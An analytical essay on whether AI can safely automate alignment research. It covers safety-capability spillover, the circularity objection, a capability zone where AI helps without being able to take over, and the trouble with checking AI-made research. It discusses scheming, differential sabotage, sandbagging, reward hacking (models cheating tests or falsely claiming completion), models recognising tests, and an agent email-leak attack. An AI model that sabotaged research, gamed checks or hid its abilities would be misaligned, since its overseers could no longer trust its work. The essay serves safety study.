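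In 2022, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make its language model GPT-3 follow instructions. Human judges preferred the answers of a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original with 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way, and ChatGPT's release that November set off a rush of investment. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* calls RLHF a crucial ingredient in making language models useful.

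Nobody knows how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) accelerated AI overall. Companies had strong reasons to want models that follow instructions, and without RLHF they might soon have found another method. Christiano has argued that holding RLHF back would have hidden what models could already do, slowing progress for a while but making later progress more abrupt. This is a fair defence, though researchers could say something similar about almost any spillover. RLHF mainly made models' existing abilities easier to use rather than giving them new knowledge. That attracted customers and money, an effect that tests of a model's abilities could miss.

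A safety method that has little effect on a model's capabilities may still speed up AI development. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to a model's initial training data to improve its behaviour. The method had only a marginal effect on the model's general capabilities, which is a good result for anyone worried about acceleration. But companies will use a well-behaved model more widely than a badly behaved one, and may earn more from it to spend on developing the next. Making any product safer, including cars and aeroplanes, has some spillover of this sort, and it would be odd to refuse to make a product safer in order to avoid it.

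### Do safety tests measure safety?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the field's tests distinguish safety from capability. It combined dozens of language models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model, which accounted for about 70% of the differences between models on those tests. It then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capability. In the table, a positive figure means that more capable models looked safer, and a negative figure means that they looked less safe.

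| Property tested | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 89% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Having confidence that matches accuracy | Calibration error | 20% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human jailbreaks | −31% |
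| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP, cybersecurity | −86% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at about 68% on average. By that standard, around half of the safety tests largely measured capability. A company can therefore train a larger model, report higher scores on these tests and present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

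These correlations measure spillover only indirectly, because they show how safety scores change as capability rises, not how safety work affects capability. The two are connected through incentives, since a team that gets credit for a higher TruthfulQA score can earn it by making the model more capable. A team could avoid this by holding the model fixed and comparing safety methods on it, as many researchers do. Ren and colleagues accept that this works in principle but say that later researchers have often ignored such norms. They suggest working on problems that will persist or grow as models improve, and leaving the rest to general progress.

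Later studies support part of this finding. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and kept 48 for their main analysis. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more with capability scores than with one another. One popular bias test mostly tracked reasoning, because its questions describe ambiguous situations and a model can fail by reasoning badly without being prejudiced. But scores on tests of whether models refuse harmful requests did not closely track capability. Models that did well on these tests tended to do badly on tests of whether they refuse harmless requests, so a high score might partly reflect excessive caution. The patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

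Results differ for tests of what AI agents do. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' inclination to act dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared models' knowledge with their behaviour in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Among the first 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones behaved worse (a correlation of −0.44), but the correlation shrank to −0.16 among 40 models. Differences between developers were larger. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found that the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in behaviour in these scenarios and more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. The groups were small and the comparison cannot establish a cause, but the result is what one would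 expect if developers' choices affect safety independently of capability.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, supports the same conclusion. It reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than general progress would predict. So safety work does not have to advance capabilities, at least when it targets how models behave. This finding is less reassuring about work meant to make models better at safety research, since research ability is a capability.

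### Would the market do it anyway?

A project to speed up a protective tool might also achieve nothing because someone else was about to build it. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes several ways this could happen. Companies may already be pursuing the best opportunities. A charity's investment may lead businesses to invest less, so the tool arrives no sooner. Better models may later make months of work easy to reproduce, or useless, as deep learning did to earlier translation software.

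Forethought answers that markets often need a year or two to adjust, and that a temporary lead is enough if it comes at a critical time. It recommends focusing on tools that few customers will pay for and on work that AI cannot quickly redo, such as projects that need human participants or biological experiments. It also expects good datasets to stay useful longer than scaffolding designed for one model.

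If the market would soon produce a capability anyway, building it early has limited benefit and does limited harm. If companies would have built a better coding agent next month, a safety group that builds one now gains at most a month of protection and accelerates AI by at most a month. People sometimes use this argument to dismiss spillover while claiming large benefits for their own project. To defend both claims, they would have to explain why companies neglected the skill so badly that a small group could improve it, yet would have no use for the improvement once they saw it. That is hard to believe of a general improvement in research ability, though it may be true of a tool for checking arms treaties.

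### Is earlier help worth the lost time?

Forethought separates applications that barely affect AI progress from those that might speed it up, and puts automated negotiation tools in the first group. These tools might add to the excitement about AI and attract investment, but they would also draw talented people away from work on more powerful models. These effects are small and partly offset each other, so the value of such a tool depends almost entirely on how well it helps people negotiate.

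For applications that could also speed up AI progress more broadly, such as automated research, Forethought proposes comparing the benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would have been if AI as a whole had arrived later. The answer can change over time, because the world loses more by forgoing AI's help as AI does more of the important work.

This is the right comparison, but nobody can yet make it with real numbers because, as Gan points out, the protective value of a month of safety research is unknown. The lost time also makes the tools less valuable. *Against racing to AGI* notes that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers can use each generation of models for only half as long before a more dangerous one replaces it.

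People disagree most about the abilities that alignment research seems to need most, such as judging an argument when there is no answer to check it against. The AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny favour developing these abilities sooner, so that AI can take over safety work before it reaches more dangerous milestones. They would prefer not to speed up those milestones, but accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

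One argument that protective uses cannot be advanced separately is that capability researchers need the same abilities. Today's models are unreliable on questions without clear answers, which holds back research of every kind. Methods that improve one kind of reasoning also tend to improve others. Asking models to think step by step, which seemed a harmless way to get better answers, worked across many subjects and helped inspire the training of later reasoning models. A technique for improving philosophical judgement could also improve judgement about which AI experiments to run.

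Faster AI progress also leaves less time for people whom AI cannot help much, such as those campaigning for a pause or negotiating an agreement. And weak reasoning may not be what stops people from handing safety research to AI. If they cannot trust a model, improving its reasoning doesn't solve the problem, and models will probably get better at reasoning without help from safety researchers. Working directly on honesty, or on models that behave differently when they notice a test, may then be just as useful and less risky.

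This is a strong argument against safety groups trying to improve general reasoning. It is much weaker against the rest of Forethought's programme, because the four means differ in how much they advance AI as a whole. Data and scaffolding can teach a model skills that others will use elsewhere. Removing barriers to adoption mostly helps people use existing models. Moving computing power from capability research to safety research can even slow capability research. Someone worried about acceleration could therefore share Forethought's goal but choose different means.

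### Three tools compared

A negotiation aid, an agent that repairs insecure code and an automated researcher could all reduce the risks of AI, but they differ greatly in how much they would advance AI itself.

| Tool | Main ability it needs | Who else wants that ability | Likely spillover to AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation aid | Finding terms that several parties would accept | Businesses, diplomats, lawyers | Small |
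| Code-hardening agent | Finding and repairing flaws in software | Almost every software company, and attackers | Moderate |
| Automated alignment researcher | Choosing, running and interpreting experiments | Every AI developer | Large |

A team could build the negotiation aid from an existing model, with examples of past agreements and a secure way for each side to enter confidential information. Little of this would help anyone train a stronger model. Forethought warns of a different danger, that better coordination could help a small group seize power. That is a reason to design the tool carefully, but it has little to do with accelerating AI.

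The code-hardening agent could also help AI developers, through better programming, and attackers, through better flaw-finding. Ren and colleagues' cybersecurity result suggests that knowledge useful for attacks rises closely with general capability, so a team that makes a stronger model to defend software will probably make a more dangerous one too. The team can limit this by using an existing model, giving defenders access first and concentrating on getting repairs installed. AI companies already spend heavily on coding agents, so a modest defensive project would probably add little to the overall pace of AI development.

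An automated researcher's ability to do safety work may be almost identical to its ability to advance AI in general. A system that can design an experiment on honesty could also design one on training efficiency, and its owner would only need to change the instructions. Even if the system was built for safety, whether it mainly does safety work depends on who has access to it and how they divide its computing time. There is therefore a much stronger case for preparing to use such systems once developers build them than for starting a safety project to build the first one.

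## Must an AI already be trustworthy before it can help make AI safe?

Preparing to use automated alignment researchers makes sense only if people will be able to rely on them. According to the circularity objection, they won't, because an AI able to solve the alignment problem would also be able to do great harm, so its developers would first have to solve the problem they wanted it to solve.

### The ordering objection

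*The Compendium* (2024), Leahy, Alfour and colleagues' case against the race to AGI, makes this charge. Suppose AI systems do the equivalent of decades of alignment research. People then have to find out whether the results are correct, mistaken or deliberately misleading. They can rely on the systems' own assurances only if they already know the systems are trustworthy. Otherwise they have to check everything, which Leahy and colleagues compare to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins.

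Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) focus more on how capable the AI would have to be. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that solving alignment requires a much deeper understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years. In their view, an AI that could succeed where those scientists failed would be clever enough to deceive people, and a weaker AI would be safer but unable to solve the problem. They write in the book that the AI required would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy", as quoted in a critical review, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*.

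Other critics make an objection that doesn't depend on what AI systems want. They argue that developers don't know how hard the alignment problem is, plan to solve it by a method nobody has ever used, and may not get a second try. People in that position usually find the problem harder and the method less effective than they expected. A developer could answer that the plan is bad but that a less careful rival would do something worse. That defence is coherent, but a developer who believes it has good reason to say publicly how risky the plan is, since other people are more likely to agree to slow down if they know the risk.

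MIRI calls it unsound to plan on using unaligned AI to align superintelligence, and thinks the work could take several generations of human researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer those researchers to be smarter than anyone now alive. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they argue that people already have roughly human motives, so modest enhancement would not create an alignment problem like AI's. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to making gold, and suggest that people a step or two beyond Einstein might get better at noticing when they were fooling themselves.

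Yudkowsky and Soares don't know whether enhancement would work, and they accept that a team of enhanced people might try to seize power. The team would also need years or decades, so governments would have to shut down frontier AI development first. They think AI built narrowly for biotechnology might speed up enhancement, so even these critics see a role for AI, but they object to relying on an AI's judgement about how to align AI.

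### How much trust does a research assistant need?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith replies by taking up Leike's idea of a minimal product for alignment, which he defines as AI labour that safely does all the mental work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. An aligned superintelligence would meet that definition, so building the minimal researcher can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence without AI help, they could also build the minimal researcher and let it help with the rest. But they might be able to build the minimal researcher and not an aligned superintelligence without AI help, in which case getting help from AI would be the only one of these two routes that worked.

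This is a good answer to anyone who wants today's human researchers to align superintelligence directly. It does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who think today's researchers can neither do that nor build the minimal researcher. The comparison sets an upper limit on how hard the minimal researcher is to build, and that limit could be very high. Carlsmith also believes the minimal researcher is much easier to build, but acknowledges people can dispute this.

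One reason to think he is right is that a researcher's motives don't need to be as close to perfect as a ruler's. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith agrees that if an AI pursued its own long-term aims with enormous power, even small flaws in those aims could be disastrous. But he sees the goal as AI that follows instructions safely, which leaves more room for error. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) similarly describes alignment as robust, reasonable compliance rather than love of humanity. A critic commenting on the review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book replied that this target is extremely difficult too, because several pressures push AI systems away from following instructions. So the two sides disagree about both how much alignment is enough and whether people can achieve even the smaller amount.

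The minimal researcher may also have an easier first task than the critics suppose. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that human-level AI could start by making a slightly more capable AI trustworthy, and would not have to align a superintelligence straight away. This first task is much the same problem people face now. Developers might run the equivalent of 10,000 excellent researchers at ten times human speed, producing 100,000 researcher-years of work every year. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that human-level AI would be useless, but it does not answer Leahy and colleagues, because the example assumes that the 10,000 researchers are trustworthy.

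Developers can also extend trust gradually. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike expected AI to take over one type of task at a time while people focused on the rest. To get large gains, he wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of all the tasks. If people still have to do 1% of the work at their old speed, total output can rise by at most a factor of 100, however fast the AI is.

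A model can debug an experiment long before anyone should let it decide whether its successor is safe. Carlsmith distinguishes the minimal researcher from what he calls "hand-off", the point at which people no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research. Even an AI that outdid human experts could work under supervision, with people stepping in only when they found a problem. But the last 1% of tasks probably includes the judgements that require the most trust. Gradual delegation lets people get a lot of useful work done before the ordering objection applies, but it may still apply at the end.

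If they can't get past it, the earlier work may still have been worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks automated research could produce evidence that the problem is too hard for people and AI to solve in time, which would help persuade governments and companies not to build superintelligence.

### A zone where AI can help but cannot take over

People can use something they don't trust if it has no opportunity to do serious harm. Carlsmith calls the range of capability where this is possible the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". In this range, frontier AI systems can radically improve safety work but can't disempower humanity, given the countermeasures people have taken. These include monitoring AI systems, securing the computers they run on, and making the rest of the world harder to attack.

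The zone exists only if AI becomes very useful before it becomes able to take over. Carlsmith offers as a reason for optimism that an AI able to escape human control could probably also do alignment research as well as the best people, partly because it would eventually have to make sure that its own successors shared its aims. If so, AI should become very useful no later than it becomes very dangerous. But it could become both at the same time, which would leave no zone, and Carlsmith allows that it might become dangerous first. A specialised system could also do great damage early on. Wiblin suggested to Cotra that a model trained to design viruses might arrive before any model that understood medicine and society well enough to work out the countermeasures.

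The zone may also differ from task to task. AI might become good enough to help rivals negotiate long before it can do alignment research, so some kinds of help could be safe to use even if others never are.

How long the zone lasts depends on its width and on the speed of progress. Suppose, on an invented scale, that AI becomes radically useful at 60 and able to take over at 80. If the most advanced AI improves by 2 points a month, the zone lasts ten months. At 10 points a month, it lasts two. Better security that moves the upper limit to 90 would add five months in the slow case but only one in the fast case. AI can help to build that security, so some of the time in the zone can be used to extend it. Pausing inside the zone would extend it further, but critics expect competition to keep developers from pausing.

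When there are several developers, the least careful one may determine when the zone ends. A company can secure its own computers and watch its own models closely, but this gives little protection against a rival's equally capable model running without those precautions.

Even a wide and lasting zone is useless if people can't get good work out of the AI systems in it, or don't devote enough computing power to trying. People also have to know whether they are in the zone. Carlsmith mentions this difficulty only briefly, but it seems to me one of the most serious, because an AI that concealed its abilities would make the zone look wider than it was. He also warns that countermeasures may be all that prevents the AI systems in the zone from being able to take over, and that these systems are probably capable enough to speed up AI development dramatically if anyone uses them for that.

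### When people must rely on an AI's choices

Carlsmith doubts that countermeasures alone could contain a superintelligence. If people keep building more capable AI, they will eventually enter what he calls the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. He thinks AI could still help with safety in that zone, as long as people have learned enough about shaping its motives and keep learning as it improves.

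This danger comes in degrees. An AI needs strong ambitions to attempt a single difficult route to power that works only if thousands of copies cooperate. If it has many easy routes, much weaker ambitions are enough, and its scruples have to rule out every route. Carlsmith thinks arguments about AI risk focus too much on the second case. There may be a period when an AI's imperfect motives are still good enough, though people would be taking a far greater risk than before.

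The critics' best argument applies at the border between the two zones. MIRI argues in *The problem* (2025) that situations where a superintelligence can't realistically take over differ fundamentally from those where it can. Good behaviour in the first is weak evidence about the second, because behaving well until a takeover is possible is an obvious strategy. A long record of helpful work inside the safer zone therefore can't show by itself that leaving that zone is safe.

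People would need another kind of evidence, such as an understanding of how training produces motives, or a reliable way to detect motives inside a model. If AI labour can help produce that evidence in time, the ordering objection fails. An AI has to be trustworthy before people give it the power to take over, but not before it can help.

### Each generation vouches for the next

Cotra is fairly optimistic about using early systems to control and align the next generation, which would then do the same for the generation after it. Each system would have to handle only a modest increase in capability, rather than the whole jump from today's models to superintelligence.

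But a chain can fail at any step. If each generation has a 95% chance of making the next one trustworthy, and the steps are independent, the chance that ten steps all succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise that chance to 90%, each step would have to be about 99% reliable.

Nobody knows the real figures, and the steps are unlikely to be independent. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. Every row starts with a 5% risk of failure at the first step.

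| What happens along the chain | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Every step carries an independent 5% risk | 60% |
| One shared fact decides whether all ten succeed or fail | 95% |
| The risk halves at each step | 90% |
| The risk grows by a quarter at each step | 15% |
| People detect half of the failures and redo those steps | 77% |

The second row shows that a shared cause of failure can make the whole chain more likely to succeed, which may be surprising. Suppose every step depends on whether one training method really makes AI honest. All ten steps then succeed or fail together, so the chain faces one 5% risk instead of ten.

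Shared causes of failure weaken layers of protection, where only one layer has to work. If three tests each miss 10% of dangerous models independently, only 0.1% of dangerous models pass all three, but if the tests all miss the same models, 10% do. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine this problem for alignment techniques, each of which may fail under certain conditions. Developers would probably use several techniques at every link of the chain, so common weaknesses could make each link much less reliable than it looked.

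Whether the risk falls or rises along the chain is probably the most important question. It could fall if each trustworthy generation produced better tools for examining the next, as supporters hope, but it could rise if deception became easier more quickly than detection did, or if methods that worked on one kind of AI stopped working on its successors. A few early successes would not settle this, because even in the fourth row there is about an 82% chance that the first three steps all succeed.

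Smaller steps help only if the risk per step falls faster than the size of the step. If halving a step halves its risk, twenty steps at 2.5% each are about as safe as ten at 5%. If halving a step cuts its risk to a quarter, because a small gap in ability is much easier to manage, twenty steps succeed 78% of the time. But if every handover carries a 5% risk however small the step, twenty steps succeed only 36% of the time.

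Redoing failed steps is a powerful remedy inside the safer zone, where people who find that a model is untrustworthy can withdraw it and try again. Beyond that zone, the model may be able to stop them. The remedy also weakens with use. Researchers at Anthropic, describing a trial-and-error approach to aligning early AGI, warn that relying on the same tests many times creates selection pressure that undermines them. Suppose the tests detect every failure, but retraining fixes only half of the faulty models and teaches the others to pass. A hidden 2.5% risk then remains at each step, and the chain succeeds about 78% of the time, hardly better than if the tests had missed half of the failures.

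Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a cruder version of this, in which a young AI tells its developers that it will betray them when it matures. The developers blame alarmist writing in its training data and train it to stop saying so.

### Sabotage

The failed links discussed so far could simply be AIs that do unreliable work. Even an honest AI can make research errors that nobody notices. Scheming is worse because an AI that pursues an aim it hides from its developers could deliberately place errors where people are least likely to look.

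Carlsmith particularly worries about differential sabotage, in which an AI does good work on making AI more capable and bad work on making it safe. Developers might see the system's obvious talent and give it more responsibility, while their safety research fell behind for no visible reason. An AI could also do what researchers call sandbagging and hold back its best ideas, and people might conclude that it couldn't solve the problem. Sabotaged research could waste effort or, worse, convince people that the next model was safe when it wasn't.

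The possibility of scheming also makes a model's success in other sciences much weaker evidence that it will do good alignment research. If an honest model does excellent work in physics, where people can check the results, they can reasonably expect it to do equally well in the parts of alignment research they can't check. But a scheming model would have strong reason to do well in physics and badly in alignment research. Alignment researchers therefore need stricter checks than other sciences use.

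As Cotra argued in reply to Wiblin, a scheming AI would have reason to sabotage defence work too. So if the AI systems doing the work are scheming, the circularity charge applies to the whole strategy.

Carlsmith sees three ways to get alignment research done despite this risk. Scheming might not arise in the systems people want to use. If it does, people might detect or prevent it. Failing that, they might get good, safe work even from AI systems that are scheming, an option he finds quite scary because it relies heavily on people being able to judge the work itself. Cotra is more hopeful about controlling early systems. If control failed and the systems helped only with capability research, she would want developers to be required to disclose this, so that the public could press for a slowdown. But people would then have to do the safety work without AI.

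### How far can people trust present systems?

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, March 2026) argued that alignment was not yet good enough for an automated alignment researcher to take over. Researchers had not fully solved dishonesty, vulnerability to deliberate attack, or reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Models were also far from reliable enough for high-stakes uses. Alignment research had concentrated on how one model behaves in an isolated conversation, and would have to extend to monitoring and aligning vast numbers of agents. A large automated research programme would itself consist of many agents.

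Yudkowsky and Soares give two older examples of how poorly developers control what they build. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told its model Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well supported, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said he had tried, without success, to fix the model's behaviour by changing the instructions that precede each user's request. In 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT agents work with users' email, and outsiders quickly found ways to make ChatGPT leak the contents of other people's accounts.

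Neither case suggests scheming, and developers have released much more capable models since. The email leaks still matter for the safer zone, because people can safely use untrusted AI only while their countermeasures work. A developer that could not stop an agent from leaking email had not yet shown that it could contain a more capable one.

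## Can people tell whether safety research done by AI is correct?

An automated researcher with no hidden aims could still reach wrong conclusions, and people could believe them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, examine this possibility in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They leave deliberate sabotage aside, but an AI that isn't scheming by their definition may still cheat on a task or exaggerate a result now and then.

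They examine the plan in which each generation of AI helps people align the next. At each step, the research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate based on all the evidence of the probability that the next model is not scheming. Developers deploy the model if that probability is high enough.

Even if the AI doesn't sabotage the research, the research can fail in two ways. People and AI may find no way to align the next model and know that they have failed, in which case they can decide not to deploy it. Or they may produce a convincing but wrong assessment of its safety. They might then deploy a model that they would have held back if they had done no research. In that case the strategy would be self-defeating, because the AI's honest help would have left people worse off than no help.

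### Why alignment research is hard to mark

Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, while a fuzzy task has none, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. People can still train an AI to do a fuzzy task if they judge the results reliably. For example, they can train it to recognise pictures of buses, even though nobody can say exactly what makes something a picture of a bus. Hard-to-supervise tasks also lack clear criteria, but people make systematic errors when judging them. People who mark such work will reward some wrong answers, and an AI trained on their marks will learn to give those answers.

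Measuring alignment is a task of this kind. Developers can't give a powerful model the chance to seize power just to see whether it would, so they have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models that they have deliberately misaligned, and probes that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge what a good result on a proxy implies about the model's behaviour when the stakes are real. They also have to combine many uncertain results into a single probability and decide which lines of research deserve more effort, and people are bad at these tasks too.

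Capability researchers can check their work more easily, because they can train a model, run a benchmark, change something and try again. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research argued that capability research can ultimately be judged by revenue or chip production, but alignment research only by fallible people. The reader concluded that capability research may be easier to automate, however hard anyone works on alignment.

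Scientists have misjudged important questions before. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. They could correct the mistake because they could test their ideas, fail and try again. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, have been less successful at correcting their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on trial and error, because they may discover that an assessment was too optimistic only by deploying a misaligned AI.

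This is too strong for models that can't yet do great harm. If a developer wrongly clears such a model, its later misbehaviour may reveal the mistake and show which tests failed. Bowkis and colleagues say that people can still judge their methods on models weaker than humans. Their argument is strongest for errors that stay hidden until a model is powerful. It also applies when a developer wrongly clears a weaker model and then uses it to assess a stronger one. Nobody knows how common such errors would be, and the paper gives no estimate.

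### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to catch

Human researchers also make mistakes that nobody notices, so the case against automating their work depends on AI being worse in some respect. Bowkis and colleagues point to false but persuasive mathematical proofs, models that oversell unfinished work, and reward hacking. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7, when given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples.

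These tasks had no honest solution, so the figures are a poor guide to how often models mislead people in ordinary work. Because people caught the cheating, it is also weak evidence that they would miss cheating elsewhere. But a model given an alignment problem beyond its ability is in much the same position as one given an impossible coding task, and the person checking its alignment work may not know that the problem was too hard.

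The paper's most worrying reason is optimisation pressure. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, which removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones. A human's draft has nine obvious errors and one subtle one, so on average 1.8 errors survive review. An AI's draft has only three errors, but all of them are subtle because of its training, so on average 2.7 survive. The AI's draft has fewer errors than the human's before review but more afterwards, and reviewers will probably trust it more because they found so few.

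Human researchers also want approval, but training adjusts an AI thousands of times to make it better at winning approval. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's four authors, described a similar effect in the game of Go in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. An AI trained against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, and then loses badly to a stronger one. A human reviewer's skill is also fixed, so an AI trained to win the reviewer's approval may learn tricks that fool the reviewer.

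An AI may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, it might save an experiment in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under examination would then know it was being tested. A careful reviewer could spot that. But models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very faint clues, so a model might identify an AI-written scenario as a test even if every human reader found it natural. These mistakes are often easy to fix once someone notices them, and developers can then check for them automatically. Optimisation pressure is harder to deal with because it acts on any check that developers use in training, including new ones.

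AI agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and reviewers miss more errors when they hurry. At present, people mostly choose the measures of success and agents try to improve the scores. If agents also start to invent the measures, a hidden flaw in one of them will affect every later study that uses it. A solution for superintelligence might also depend on concepts that people can't understand at all, even with more time to review it.

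The remaining reason is that copies of the same AI model working as researchers are likely to be wrong about the same things, because they all had the same training. Human researchers may share some prejudices, but their educations differ.

### Tests that share a flaw

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model is not scheming. If the papers are treated as independent evidence, they make scheming look very unlikely. But if all ten assume the same theory of why models behave as they do, and that theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading.

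Several tests together can be much weaker than they look, even when they share only some of their blind spots. Suppose five tests each miss 10% of dangerous models. If the tests are independent, all five miss the same dangerous model once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). If instead a shared flaw defeats all five 5% of the time, each test can still have the same 10% miss rate and look no worse by itself. But all five will miss about 5% of dangerous models, which is 5,000 times as many.

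To see how this affects an assessment, suppose also that developers think a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, that safe models always pass the tests, and that this model passes them all.

| Tests the model has passed | How often a dangerous model would pass them all | Remaining chance that this model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% |
| One | 10% | 2.4% |
| Five independent tests | 0.001% | 0.00025% |
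| Five tests with the shared flaw | 5% | 1.2% |
| Fifty tests with the shared flaw | 5% | 1.2% |
| Five with the shared flaw and one without it | 0.5% | 0.12% |

When the five tests share the flaw, the last four only halve the risk that remained after the first. Another 45 tests of the same kind would reduce the risk almost no further, while a single test that fails for unrelated reasons would cut it tenfold. AI labour makes it very cheap to run another 45 tests, but it is less clear whether it also makes it cheaper to find a test that fails for unrelated reasons.

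Developers could look for flaws shared by two tests by running both on models they have deliberately made dangerous. Out of 200 such models, about two would get past both tests if the tests were independent, and about ten would if they shared a flaw, which is a large enough difference to notice. This works only if the flaw affects the tests on these models as well as on the real model.

Some dependencies don't show up when things are compared two at a time. If someone tosses two coins and places a third heads up when they match and tails up when they don't, any two of the coins look independent, but all three show heads a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can be related in this way, and that the relations can change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed this couldn't happen would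 become unreliable at once.

An AI could pick the few most important papers for people to combine, but people would then be relying on its judgement about which papers matter. Engineers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, sometimes draw networks showing how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These networks should help with the dependencies people know about, but they won't include a shared assumption that nobody has noticed.

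### Which research can people check?

These points don't apply equally to all alignment research. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people can evaluate them. In the first, which he calls "number-go-up" research, researchers try to improve a clear measure, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Some alignment work is of this kind, such as reducing how often a model cheats. In the second, normal science, people ask less clear-cut questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data, but they can check their answers using experiments and mathematics, and scientists have a good record of reaching agreement. He puts much of current alignment research in this second category, including an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code then misbehaved in unrelated ways.

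The record is much poorer for conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy or in forecasting the distant future. Carlsmith counts relativity as normal science because physicists could test it, even though it was an enormous conceptual advance. Alignment research is conceptual when it concerns dangers that don't exist yet, or plans that people can't try out before they have to rely on them.

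Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to make the conceptual work easier to check. Empirical alignment researchers have unusually good access to what they study, since they can look inside a model, change it and quickly run it again. Thousands of automated researchers could test ways of supervising AI, study how models behave in unfamiliar situations, and improve tools for reading a model's internal activity. People could then use the best methods to decide how far to trust AI on questions that experiments can't answer.

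Carlsmith argues that people could build an AI that does conceptual research without first doing much of that research themselves, just as they could build an AI physicist without doing much physics. He is cautiously optimistic that building the minimal alignment researcher needs no major conceptual advance that people can't check. But he concedes that deciding whether this researcher is safe is partly conceptual, because someone has to fit many kinds of evidence into one judgement, which Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get wrong. Carlsmith's plan therefore depends on people making this judgement well at least once, for a system of roughly human ability, before they have the help that would make it easier.

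Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked on Forethought's plans for protective AI tools, uses different categories. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), which Forethought published in November, separates empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once people know what they want to measure. Choosing what to measure counts as conceptual research, even though the same researchers usually do both today, because it is often the hardest part and will be the hardest to hand over to AI.

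Direct alignment work is engineering meant to make a particular AI system more aligned. An AI might check training data for examples that teach bad habits, watch another model during training, or give the feedback that model learns from. In the most ambitious version, an AI that already cared enough about being aligned would reflect on each change to itself and accept those that made it more aligned. Cotton-Barratt sees a danger in this because people would struggle to be sure that the AI's motives were good enough at the start.

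He doesn't think speeding up the automation of empirical research is a priority, because it needs almost the same abilities as capability research and so will come anyway. Good measures for the automated researchers to work towards will then be scarce, which makes conceptual work more valuable. He calls speeding up conceptual automation "somewhat fraught", since it could contribute to dangerous technologies, but thinks it is probably good on balance. To speed it up, people could collect examples of good reasoning for models to learn from, or design tests of conceptual ability for developers to aim at. He also suggests working directly on ways for AI to take a more active part in its own alignment, which researchers could then test by experiment.

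Cotton-Barratt also considers a case in which developers are better at training aligned models than at measuring how aligned they are. Developers would then get better results by following their best guess about training than by trying to raise alignment scores. A large number of automated researchers, however, would be very good at raising those scores.

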